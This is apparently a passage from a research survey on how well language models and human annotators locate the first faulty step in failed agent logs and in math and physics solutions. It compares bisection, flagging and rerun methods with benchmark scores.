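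*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the generated logs alone, GPT-5.5 scored 51.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 37.3%. The researchers then told the models to keep looking for unexamined evidence. After three more rounds, GPT-5.5's score had fallen to 43.7%. These logs have a median length of only 2,400 tokens, so there was little left to find, and the pressure to continue probably led the model to abandon correct answers.

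On 50 much longer failure logs, with a median of 286,000 tokens, the same instruction raised Opus 4.8's score for identifying the type of failure from 0.471 to 0.608. A search of a long log therefore benefits from going back for evidence it missed. Bisection can't do this because it discards half of the log at every step.

### Narrowing the search without discarding the log

A model can also narrow the search while still reading the whole log. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) first have a model flag up to five suspicious steps, or three in the short generated logs. The model then reads the complete log with a note to pay special attention to those steps, which don't have to be adjacent.

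Two methods choose the steps. One checks the log step by step and continues after the first suspected error. The other looks for two warning signs: an agent acting outside its role, and an agent repeating a command. A control flags steps at random. None of the methods was given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | GPT-4o, generated | GPT-4o, hand-built | DeepSeek-R1, generated | DeepSeek-R1, hand-built |
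|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 13.5% | 3.5% | 19.8% | 1.9% |
| Halving | 16.6% | 6.9% | 31.0% | 9.3% |
| Random flags | 31.8% | 14.8% | 34.1% | 11.1% |
| Flags from step-by-step reading | 32.5% | 25.9% | 35.7% | 13.0% |
| Flags from the two warning signs | 33.3% | 27.8% | 35.7% | 20.4% |

On the generated logs, random flags did almost as well as carefully chosen ones, so most of the improvement can't have come from narrowing the search to the right place. Some of the improvement may come from the wording of the final prompt. Differences between the two experiments may also have contributed, because the GPT-4o scores for reading the whole log and for halving are identical to those in the original study.

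The choice of which steps to flag mattered more in the long, hand-built logs. With GPT-4o, flagging steps by warning signs nearly doubled the accuracy achieved with random flags and used fewer tokens than bisection (24,657 per log). The five flagged steps included the right one in 43% of these logs, and the model named it in 28%. Because the flags were only advice, the model could still choose another step if they were wrong, whereas bisection can't recover after choosing the wrong half.

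Halving also did much better with DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, and beat the other two original methods on the generated logs. This fits the suspicion that GPT-4o did worse because the halving prompt didn't let it reason before answering, although R1 differs from GPT-4o in other ways.

### Correcting a step and running the system again

The definition of a decisive error suggests correcting one step, rerunning the rest and checking whether the system now succeeds. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to label failed runs automatically. DeepSeek-R1 reads the log, the error messages and the correct solution, then proposes a small correction to the first step. If the rerun still fails, the procedure moves on to the second step, and so on until a correction makes the run succeed.

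Testing a step by correcting it and rerunning the system doesn't work well with bisection. Suppose the decisive error is at step 20. Correcting step 30 fails because the error has already happened, and correcting step 10 may fail because the system may still make the same mistake at step 20. A failed rerun therefore doesn't show whether the decisive error is earlier or later.

Testing steps in order has its own weakness, because a rerun can succeed by luck. If each rerun from a sound step has a 10% chance of avoiding the later error, and the error is at step 10, the procedure has a 61% chance of wrongly identifying an earlier step as the faulty one.

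Zhang, Wang and colleagues also made failures with known causes by corrupting one step of a successful run and keeping the run if it then failed. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled runs, which they used to train a small, eight-billion-parameter model to read a whole log and identify the decisive step. On Who&When, without being given the correct answers, it found 37.3% of the decisive steps in the generated logs and 20.7% in the hand-built ones. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, found 5.6% and 3.5%. The compute-heavy search is needed only to make the training data, after which the model reads each log once.

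*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses the problem of luck by resampling a step and measuring how much the distribution of outcomes changes.

### Halving on longer logs

Two studies from August 2026 tested halving on larger collections of longer logs. For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs of agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. The logs average 73 messages, and experts marked the earliest decision that established each failure. Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs from coding, travel planning and other tasks. These runs average 156 steps. They also tested five models on a fixed subset of 200 runs.

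The table shows how often each method found the exact step.

| Logs | Model | Whole log at once | Step by step | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,243 web searches | GPT-5.5 | 38.3% | 31.3% | 39.0% |
| 1,243 web searches | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.8% | 22.7% | 29.1% |
| 1,243 web searches | Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.1% | 23.1% | 32.8% |
| 1,140 mixed tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 200 mixed tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.0% | 15.5% |
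| 200 mixed tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| 200 mixed tasks | Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| 200 mixed tasks | Qwen3.5-35B | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

Step-by-step reading ranked first in the 2025 study but now usually does worse than reading the whole log once. Bisection does about as well as a single reading on the web searches, leading by four to nine logs. On the full set of mixed tasks, it found fewer than half as many errors as a single reading.

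Halving also took longer and used more tokens than reading the log once. On a sample of 100 web searches, GPT-5.5 read about 203,000 tokens per log instead of 69,000, and took 133 seconds instead of 39. Halving was also less accurate at identifying the cause of the failure (46.7% compared with 52.0%).

Disagreement over the labels limits what we can conclude from any of these scores. Two annotators who independently labelled the same mixed-task log chose the same step only 40% of the time, and experts had to resolve the disagreements.

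The most accurate method in each study searches broadly first, then inspects closely. In Liang and colleagues' system, also called SearchAuditor, the model reads the log three times with different instructions: once freely, once working back from requirements the answer failed to meet, and once working forward in time. A final call compares the three reports with the original messages around each suspected step. With GPT-5.5, the system found the exact faulty step in 44.9% of logs and used about four times as many tokens as a single reading.

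In a test on 300 logs, the full system scored 49.0%. Replacing the three kinds of reading with three identical ones reduced the score to 46.0%, and replacing the final comparison with a vote reduced it to 44.3%. Liang and colleagues also restarted Kimi K2.6's failed runs at the suspected step with advice on how to continue, and 17.4% succeeded, compared with 9.4% when the agent just started again.

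Zhang, Feng and colleagues' own method summarizes sections of the log, picks candidate steps and retrieves their original text. It also retrieves the instruction each candidate was following, to check whether the error began there. It found the exact step in 24.1% of the 1,140 logs. But narrowing the search doesn't guarantee good results. *FALAT* (2026), which does so by following the dependencies between steps, found the exact step in only 2.8% of logs in the same test, though it reached 18.0% on the smaller set with Kimi K3.

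### Halving with real state tests

None of these methods tests an intermediate state. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) test such states by restarting a coding agent from points in its own failed run. At each point, they rebuild the files exactly, let the agent continue several times and count how often it succeeds. They begin with eight continuations at regular intervals, then halve the stretches where the success rate falls most. In one run, the success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 after a search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code.

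This takes far more work than reading a log. The 47 failed runs in the main experiment needed an average of 331 continuations each, including about 55 used to test the labels of AI judges. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeats of the search using the success rates they had measured, the repeats found the same step only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time.

More continuations would reduce the noise, but in 30 of the 47 failed runs the chance of success declined over several steps rather than at a single turning point. The search was more reliable at finding a point after which the agent had almost no chance of recovering. Restarting the agent once a fresh attempt was clearly more likely to succeed than continuing would have raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%.

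Four AI judges read the same failed runs, and only seven of their 188 answers named the step where the success rate fell most. The success rate did not fall at all at 64 of the 95 labelled steps that Shen and colleagues tested. *VERSE* (2026) similarly finds that reading a log identifies the kind of failure much more reliably than the faulty step, and concludes that locating the step requires running the agent again.

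However, a label can be right even if the success rate doesn't fall at the labeled step. If an agent almost always makes the same mistake at step 20, its chance of success is already low after step 19, and making the mistake barely lowers it further. Like rollouts, restarts measure whether a model can still succeed, not whether its steps are correct.

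## How well people and models locate the first error

To test whether a model can find the first faulty step, researchers need solutions where that step is already known. For written reasoning, people usually have to identify it, and they often disagree.

Before labelling their physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot to measure how well annotators agreed. Six annotators trained on worked examples, then independently marked 18 solutions. Pairs agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step of the error only 43% of the time, or 64% if a difference of one step counts as agreement. They disagreed most about exploration, in which a solver tries an approach and then drops it.

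People agree much more closely about simple puzzles. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) uses a collection of 2,186 AI-written solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five kinds, at least three people without special expertise looked for the first mistake in each solution. Their agreement was between 0.979 and 0.998, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This suggests that people can locate errors reliably when every step has one clear meaning, and that much of the disagreement over physics was about what counts as an error.

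### Labelling the physics solutions

The main physics study used 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer despite an error.

The label marks the earliest false claim, even if a later step repairs it or a different mistake causes the wrong answer. In an example from the annotators' instructions, step 2 of a solution gives the height a body fell from as 2R, when the height given in the problem is R. The first error is at step 2, even though a separate mistake at step 7 determines the final number.

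Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 separately labelled all 237 through a structured debate. When the physicists and the models both named a step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The final labels therefore depend partly on one person's judgement, especially for the 24 solutions with right answers, where the author decided 16 of the labels.

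### What eight models found

Eight models then read each problem and its complete solution but did not see the correct answer. They had to decide whether the solution contained an error and, if so, name the first faulty step. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates in the table, so a model that guesses scores about 0.5.

| Model | Faulty solutions flagged | Sound solutions passed | Balanced accuracy |
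|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 8% | 0.525 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 38% | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 34% | 74% | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 54% | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 84% | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 90% | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 96% | 0.844 |

The mean was 0.637, but the models differed widely. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught nearly every faulty solution only because it flagged nearly every solution. Fable 5 caught almost three-quarters of the faulty solutions and flagged few correct ones.

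On average, the models named the right step in 26.1% of the 107 faulty solutions. They missed the error entirely in 38%, named too early a step in 15% and named too late a step in 21%. If they had flagged the same solutions but picked steps at random, they would have been right about 8% of the time. The average score, corrected for chance, was 0.199, where 0 is random placement and 1 is perfect.

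Counting answers within one step as correct raised the models' score by 11 percentage points, less than the 14 points it would have added for random placement, so the models were not just narrowly missing the right step. Doubtful labels explain some of the misses. The average score rose to 38% on the 19 solutions where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed on the step.

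When the researchers also gave the models the correct final answer, the models flagged 84% of the faulty solutions, up from 62%, but named the right step in only 38%, up from 26%.

### From simple puzzles to university proofs

According to *FaithSieve* (2026), Tyen and colleagues' BIG-Bench Mistake was the first test built around finding the first mistake. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, was right 53% of the time on puzzles where human annotators hardly ever disagreed. Asking a model about each step separately made it more likely to report errors in correct solutions, probably because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

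ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, moved the task to mathematics. Its score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that accepts everything scores zero. The highest score cited in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is 78.3, from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to grade steps. A model from the same family still did best in the comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). Scores are higher on the grade-school problems, the easiest part of ProcessBench. In a 2026 test on these problems by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 located the first error in 81% of faulty solutions and accepted 95% of correct ones, for a score of about 87.

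Pandit and colleagues built a harder test from 200 solutions that leading 2025 models wrote for competition problems. Annotation took more than 500 hours. The model that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on the new test. GPT-5 did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 90% on whole solutions, 87% on single steps and 71% on finding the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83% on single steps but only 52% on finding the first error. Weaker models marked nearly every step as correct.

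Kong, Wu and colleagues (*AdvancedMathBench*, 2026) question whether the first error is the right target. AI-written proofs often contain a small slip before the mistake that invalidates the argument, so their annotators read the whole proof and separated fatal errors from ones that a minor correction would fix. If a proof has a notation slip at step 3 and an invalid inference at step 9, the correct answer on a test of first errors might be step 3, but these annotators would mark step 9 as the first fatal error.

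One test of models used 888 proofs, mostly at university level. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but its explanation matched the experts' account of the error in only 55%. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones.

In all these studies, people and models were better at telling that a solution was faulty than at locating the fault. The rows in this table measure different things, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

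| Who judged, and how they were scored | Whether there is an error | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators in the physics pilot (agreement between pairs) | 86% | 43% |
| Eight models on faulty physics solutions (average) | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5 on Hard2Verify (balanced accuracy) | 90% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 on invalid proofs in AdvancedMathBench | 73% | 55%, including the explanation |

In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked models to find the first error in incorrect solutions to grade-school problems. The best model located 55% of the first errors, or 64% when it also had a complete worked solution. On more advanced problems with longer solutions, the best results were 43% without a worked solution and 50% with one. A model's ability to solve a problem had little to do with whether it found the error.

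Qwen2.5-72B-Math, for example, is good at solving problems but often failed to fix the first error in a student's attempt, even when researchers gave it a worked solution. Instead, it added false steps later on to reach the right answer.

### Why step labels can still be useful

*AgentProcessBench* compares judging single steps with finding the first error, using 1,000 runs of AI agents containing 8,509 steps. Experts labelled each step as correct, neutral or wrong, and pairs of them agreed on 89% of the steps. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 81.6% on single steps and 65.8% on the first error. The second score also counts runs that the model correctly judged to be error-free.

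Locating the first error is harder partly because the model has to accept every step before the error and then catch the error itself. If each verdict independently has a 95% chance of being right, the model finds a first error at step 10 only about 60% of the time.

Random step sampling can still estimate how common faults are when some verdicts are wrong. In Hard2Verify, 42% of the steps are faulty. GPT-5's published averages imply that it judged about 94% of one kind of step, faulty or correct, accurately and 79% of the other. If it was less accurate on faulty steps, as the weaker models were, it would flag about 36% of all steps. A checker who knows these error rates can use the earlier correction formula to recover the true 42%, even though the same model often fails to name the first error. But the error rates must come from similar material, because a model that does well on school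 problems may do much worse on proofs.

*AgentProcessBench* labels a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Pandit and colleagues use a similar rule. Under this rule, every line after the slip in the bookkeeper's account would count as wrong. A sample of such labels therefore measures how much of the derivation the errors affected, not how many errors there were.

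This makes failures easy to detect by sampling. In failed runs of one set of customer-service tasks, 48% of the steps were wrong by this rule, so three random steps would include at least one wrong step about 86% of the time. However, the checker has to know what happened earlier in the run, which takes more work than an ordinary step check.

### Why an error can show up late

In an example from Srivatsa and colleagues, a student must find Matt's current age, given that James is 30 and that in five years Matt will be twice as old as James. At step 5, the student writes 2(x + 5) = 35 instead of x + 5 = 2 × 35. The algebra that follows is valid, and at step 9 the student concludes that Matt is 12.5. A reader who skims step 5 may notice a problem only at step 9, because Matt should be older than James.

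When tested, models tended to place misunderstandings of the question much later than they occurred. They showed no such tendency with calculation mistakes.

Wang and colleagues try to use this delay to find the source. They divide a solution into passages and have a model check whether each one follows from the problem and the earlier passages, and whether it is a valid basis for the next passage. They prove that using only the first check will miss some inconsistencies, because two solutions can pass it at exactly the same points even though only one breaks down at the next transition.

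Their method has three stages:

1. The model answers both questions for every passage.
2. If a passage passes the first test but fails the second, the model splits it and the next passage into smaller steps and checks again.
3. The model takes the earliest remaining failure as the place where the error became visible. It then lists up to five possible sources, rewrites each one and checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. It uses the results to choose the source.

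The table shows how often the method found the first error in faulty solutions, compared with reading the whole solution at once and with a method that checks passages in order.

| Material | Model | Whole solution at once | Checking in order | Tracing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | Qwen2.5 32B | 46% | 68% | 68% |
| Grade-school mathematics | Qwen2.5 72B | 66% | 71% | 77% |
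| Grade-school mathematics | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81% | 80% | 81% |
| Grade-school mathematics | Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 69% | 71% |
| Medical reasoning | Qwen2.5 32B | 18% | 28% | 40% |
| Medical reasoning | Qwen2.5 72B | 27% | 29% | 38% |
| Medical reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% | 34% | 42% |
| Medical reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 12% | 27% |

Tracing back helped little on the 400 grade-school solutions and more on the 450 medical ones. But the researchers had inserted the medical errors, and the method also raised more false alarms there. With Qwen2.5 32B, it accepted 71% of the sound medical solutions, compared with 99% when the model read each solution all at once.

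A test on arithmetic problems of increasing depth better supports the idea that delay is the cause. On the shallowest problems, checking in order scored 99% and tracing back scored 98%. On the deepest, where an error could spread further, checking in order scored 47% and tracing back scored 57%.

The third stage, the search for the source, was essential. With Qwen2.5 32B on the grade-school solutions, a version without any of the additions found 56% of the errors. Adding only the second question and the closer inspection reduced this to 45%. Detecting an inconsistency sooner is therefore not enough if the model then reports the step where it detected the inconsistency as the error.

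Later steps can also help a checker recognize an error. When Yeadon and colleagues changed their test to show the models a solution one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, exact localization fell from 26% to 20%. Some of that drop may have come from making the models judge every step separately, which tends to add false alarms.

### Finding errors in a model's own reasoning

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether clear step boundaries help models find their own mistakes. They asked eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, to write solutions one complete thought at a time. When a solution was wrong, they told the model to find the first faulty thought and continue from just before it. For comparison, the models also wrote ordinary continuous reasoning and quoted the passage where they thought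 they had gone wrong.

With separate thoughts, 60% to 80% of the restarts began from a point with no earlier error, compared with 30% to 45% with continuous reasoning. Restarts from an error-free point were also two to four times as likely to produce the right answer as restarts from a point after an error.

These figures count a restart as error-free even if the model goes back too far, so they don't measure how often it locates the error exactly. A model that always blamed its first thought would score 100%. Samanta and colleagues found that the larger models' choices clustered around the right thought, so excessive caution doesn't explain those models' results. But the reference labels came from three other language models, which all chose the same thought only 51% of the time. When the three disagreed, the researchers used the earliest choice. They regard the results as a comparison between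 the two ways of writing, not as a measure of absolute accuracy.

In this test, the models were told that their answers were wrong, which a checker also knows at the start of a bisection. Without this information, a single check caught 68% of wrong answers but also rejected 33% of right ones. Over several rounds of correction, the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

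### Errors that don't spoil the answer

Yeadon and colleagues examined the 24 physics solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, and sorted the errors by their role in the solution.

| Role of the error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Repaired later, or part of an abandoned approach | 8 |
| In a side remark that the answer did not need | 7 |
| In a calculation, but without effect on the requested result | 7 |
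| In the argument for the answer, which was right by luck | 2 |

In one of the calculation errors, the solver included the same wrong factor, either 1 or −1, in two parts of the problem. The final formula multiplied the two parts together, so the factor cancelled out.

Eight repaired or exploratory errors are too few to give a reliable rate, and the researchers did not classify the 83 solutions with wrong answers in this way. BIG-Bench Mistake offers a larger sample. Its published totals imply that at least 201 of its 662 solutions with right answers, or 30%, contain a mistake. The totals don't show how many of these mistakes a later step repaired and how many never mattered. Some solvers may also have guessed the right answer.

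Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model that made an error would make it again. They had GPT-6 Astra locate 3,197 errors in failed solutions that two other models wrote to very hard questions. In a sample of 48 errors, another model confirmed 88%. For each error, the researchers wrote a short question that tested only the operation at that step, and put it four times to the model that had made the error.

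The model failed at least half the time for only 16% of the errors. For the other 84%, it answered correctly at least three times out of four, so most of the errors were occasional slips rather than consistent misunderstandings. This is encouraging for repeated checks, which reduce random errors but not consistent ones. However, a model that answers a separate question correctly may still accept the error when the error appears in a plausible solution.

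Li and colleagues also corrected single steps where the model's error was persistent and let the model continue. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.8-27B then succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 17% when it continued from the same point without help. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, its success rate rose only from 5.2% to 5.9%. Locating and fixing one error may therefore help little if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

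### What the scores imply for each method

For random step sampling, the studies better support using a model to estimate how common faults are than relying on it to find one rare fault, because many models flag correct steps as faulty and others accept almost every step.

The scores matter for debates in which one side has to point to the faulty step. When the eight models flagged a faulty physics solution, they named the right step only about 42% of the time. A debater with that success rate would often know that an argument was wrong and still lose. Refereed games between computer programs don't depend on this skill.

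The scores are only indirect evidence about bisection, because none of these tests asked a model whether everything in an intermediate state was correct. The physics solutions with wrong answers had a median of 12.5 steps, so a bisection would need three or four state checks. If errors were independent, each check would have to be right about 75% to 81% of the time for the bisection to find the right step 42% of the time.

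The closest available figure is the models' accuracy at judging whether a whole solution contains an error. A checker could ask the same question about a prefix. If Fable 5's balanced accuracy of 0.844 held for every prefix, it would get three checks all right about 60% of the time, and four about 51%. These are rough estimates, because a prefix may give fewer clues than a complete solution, and a model that overlooks an error in one prefix will probably overlook it in the next.
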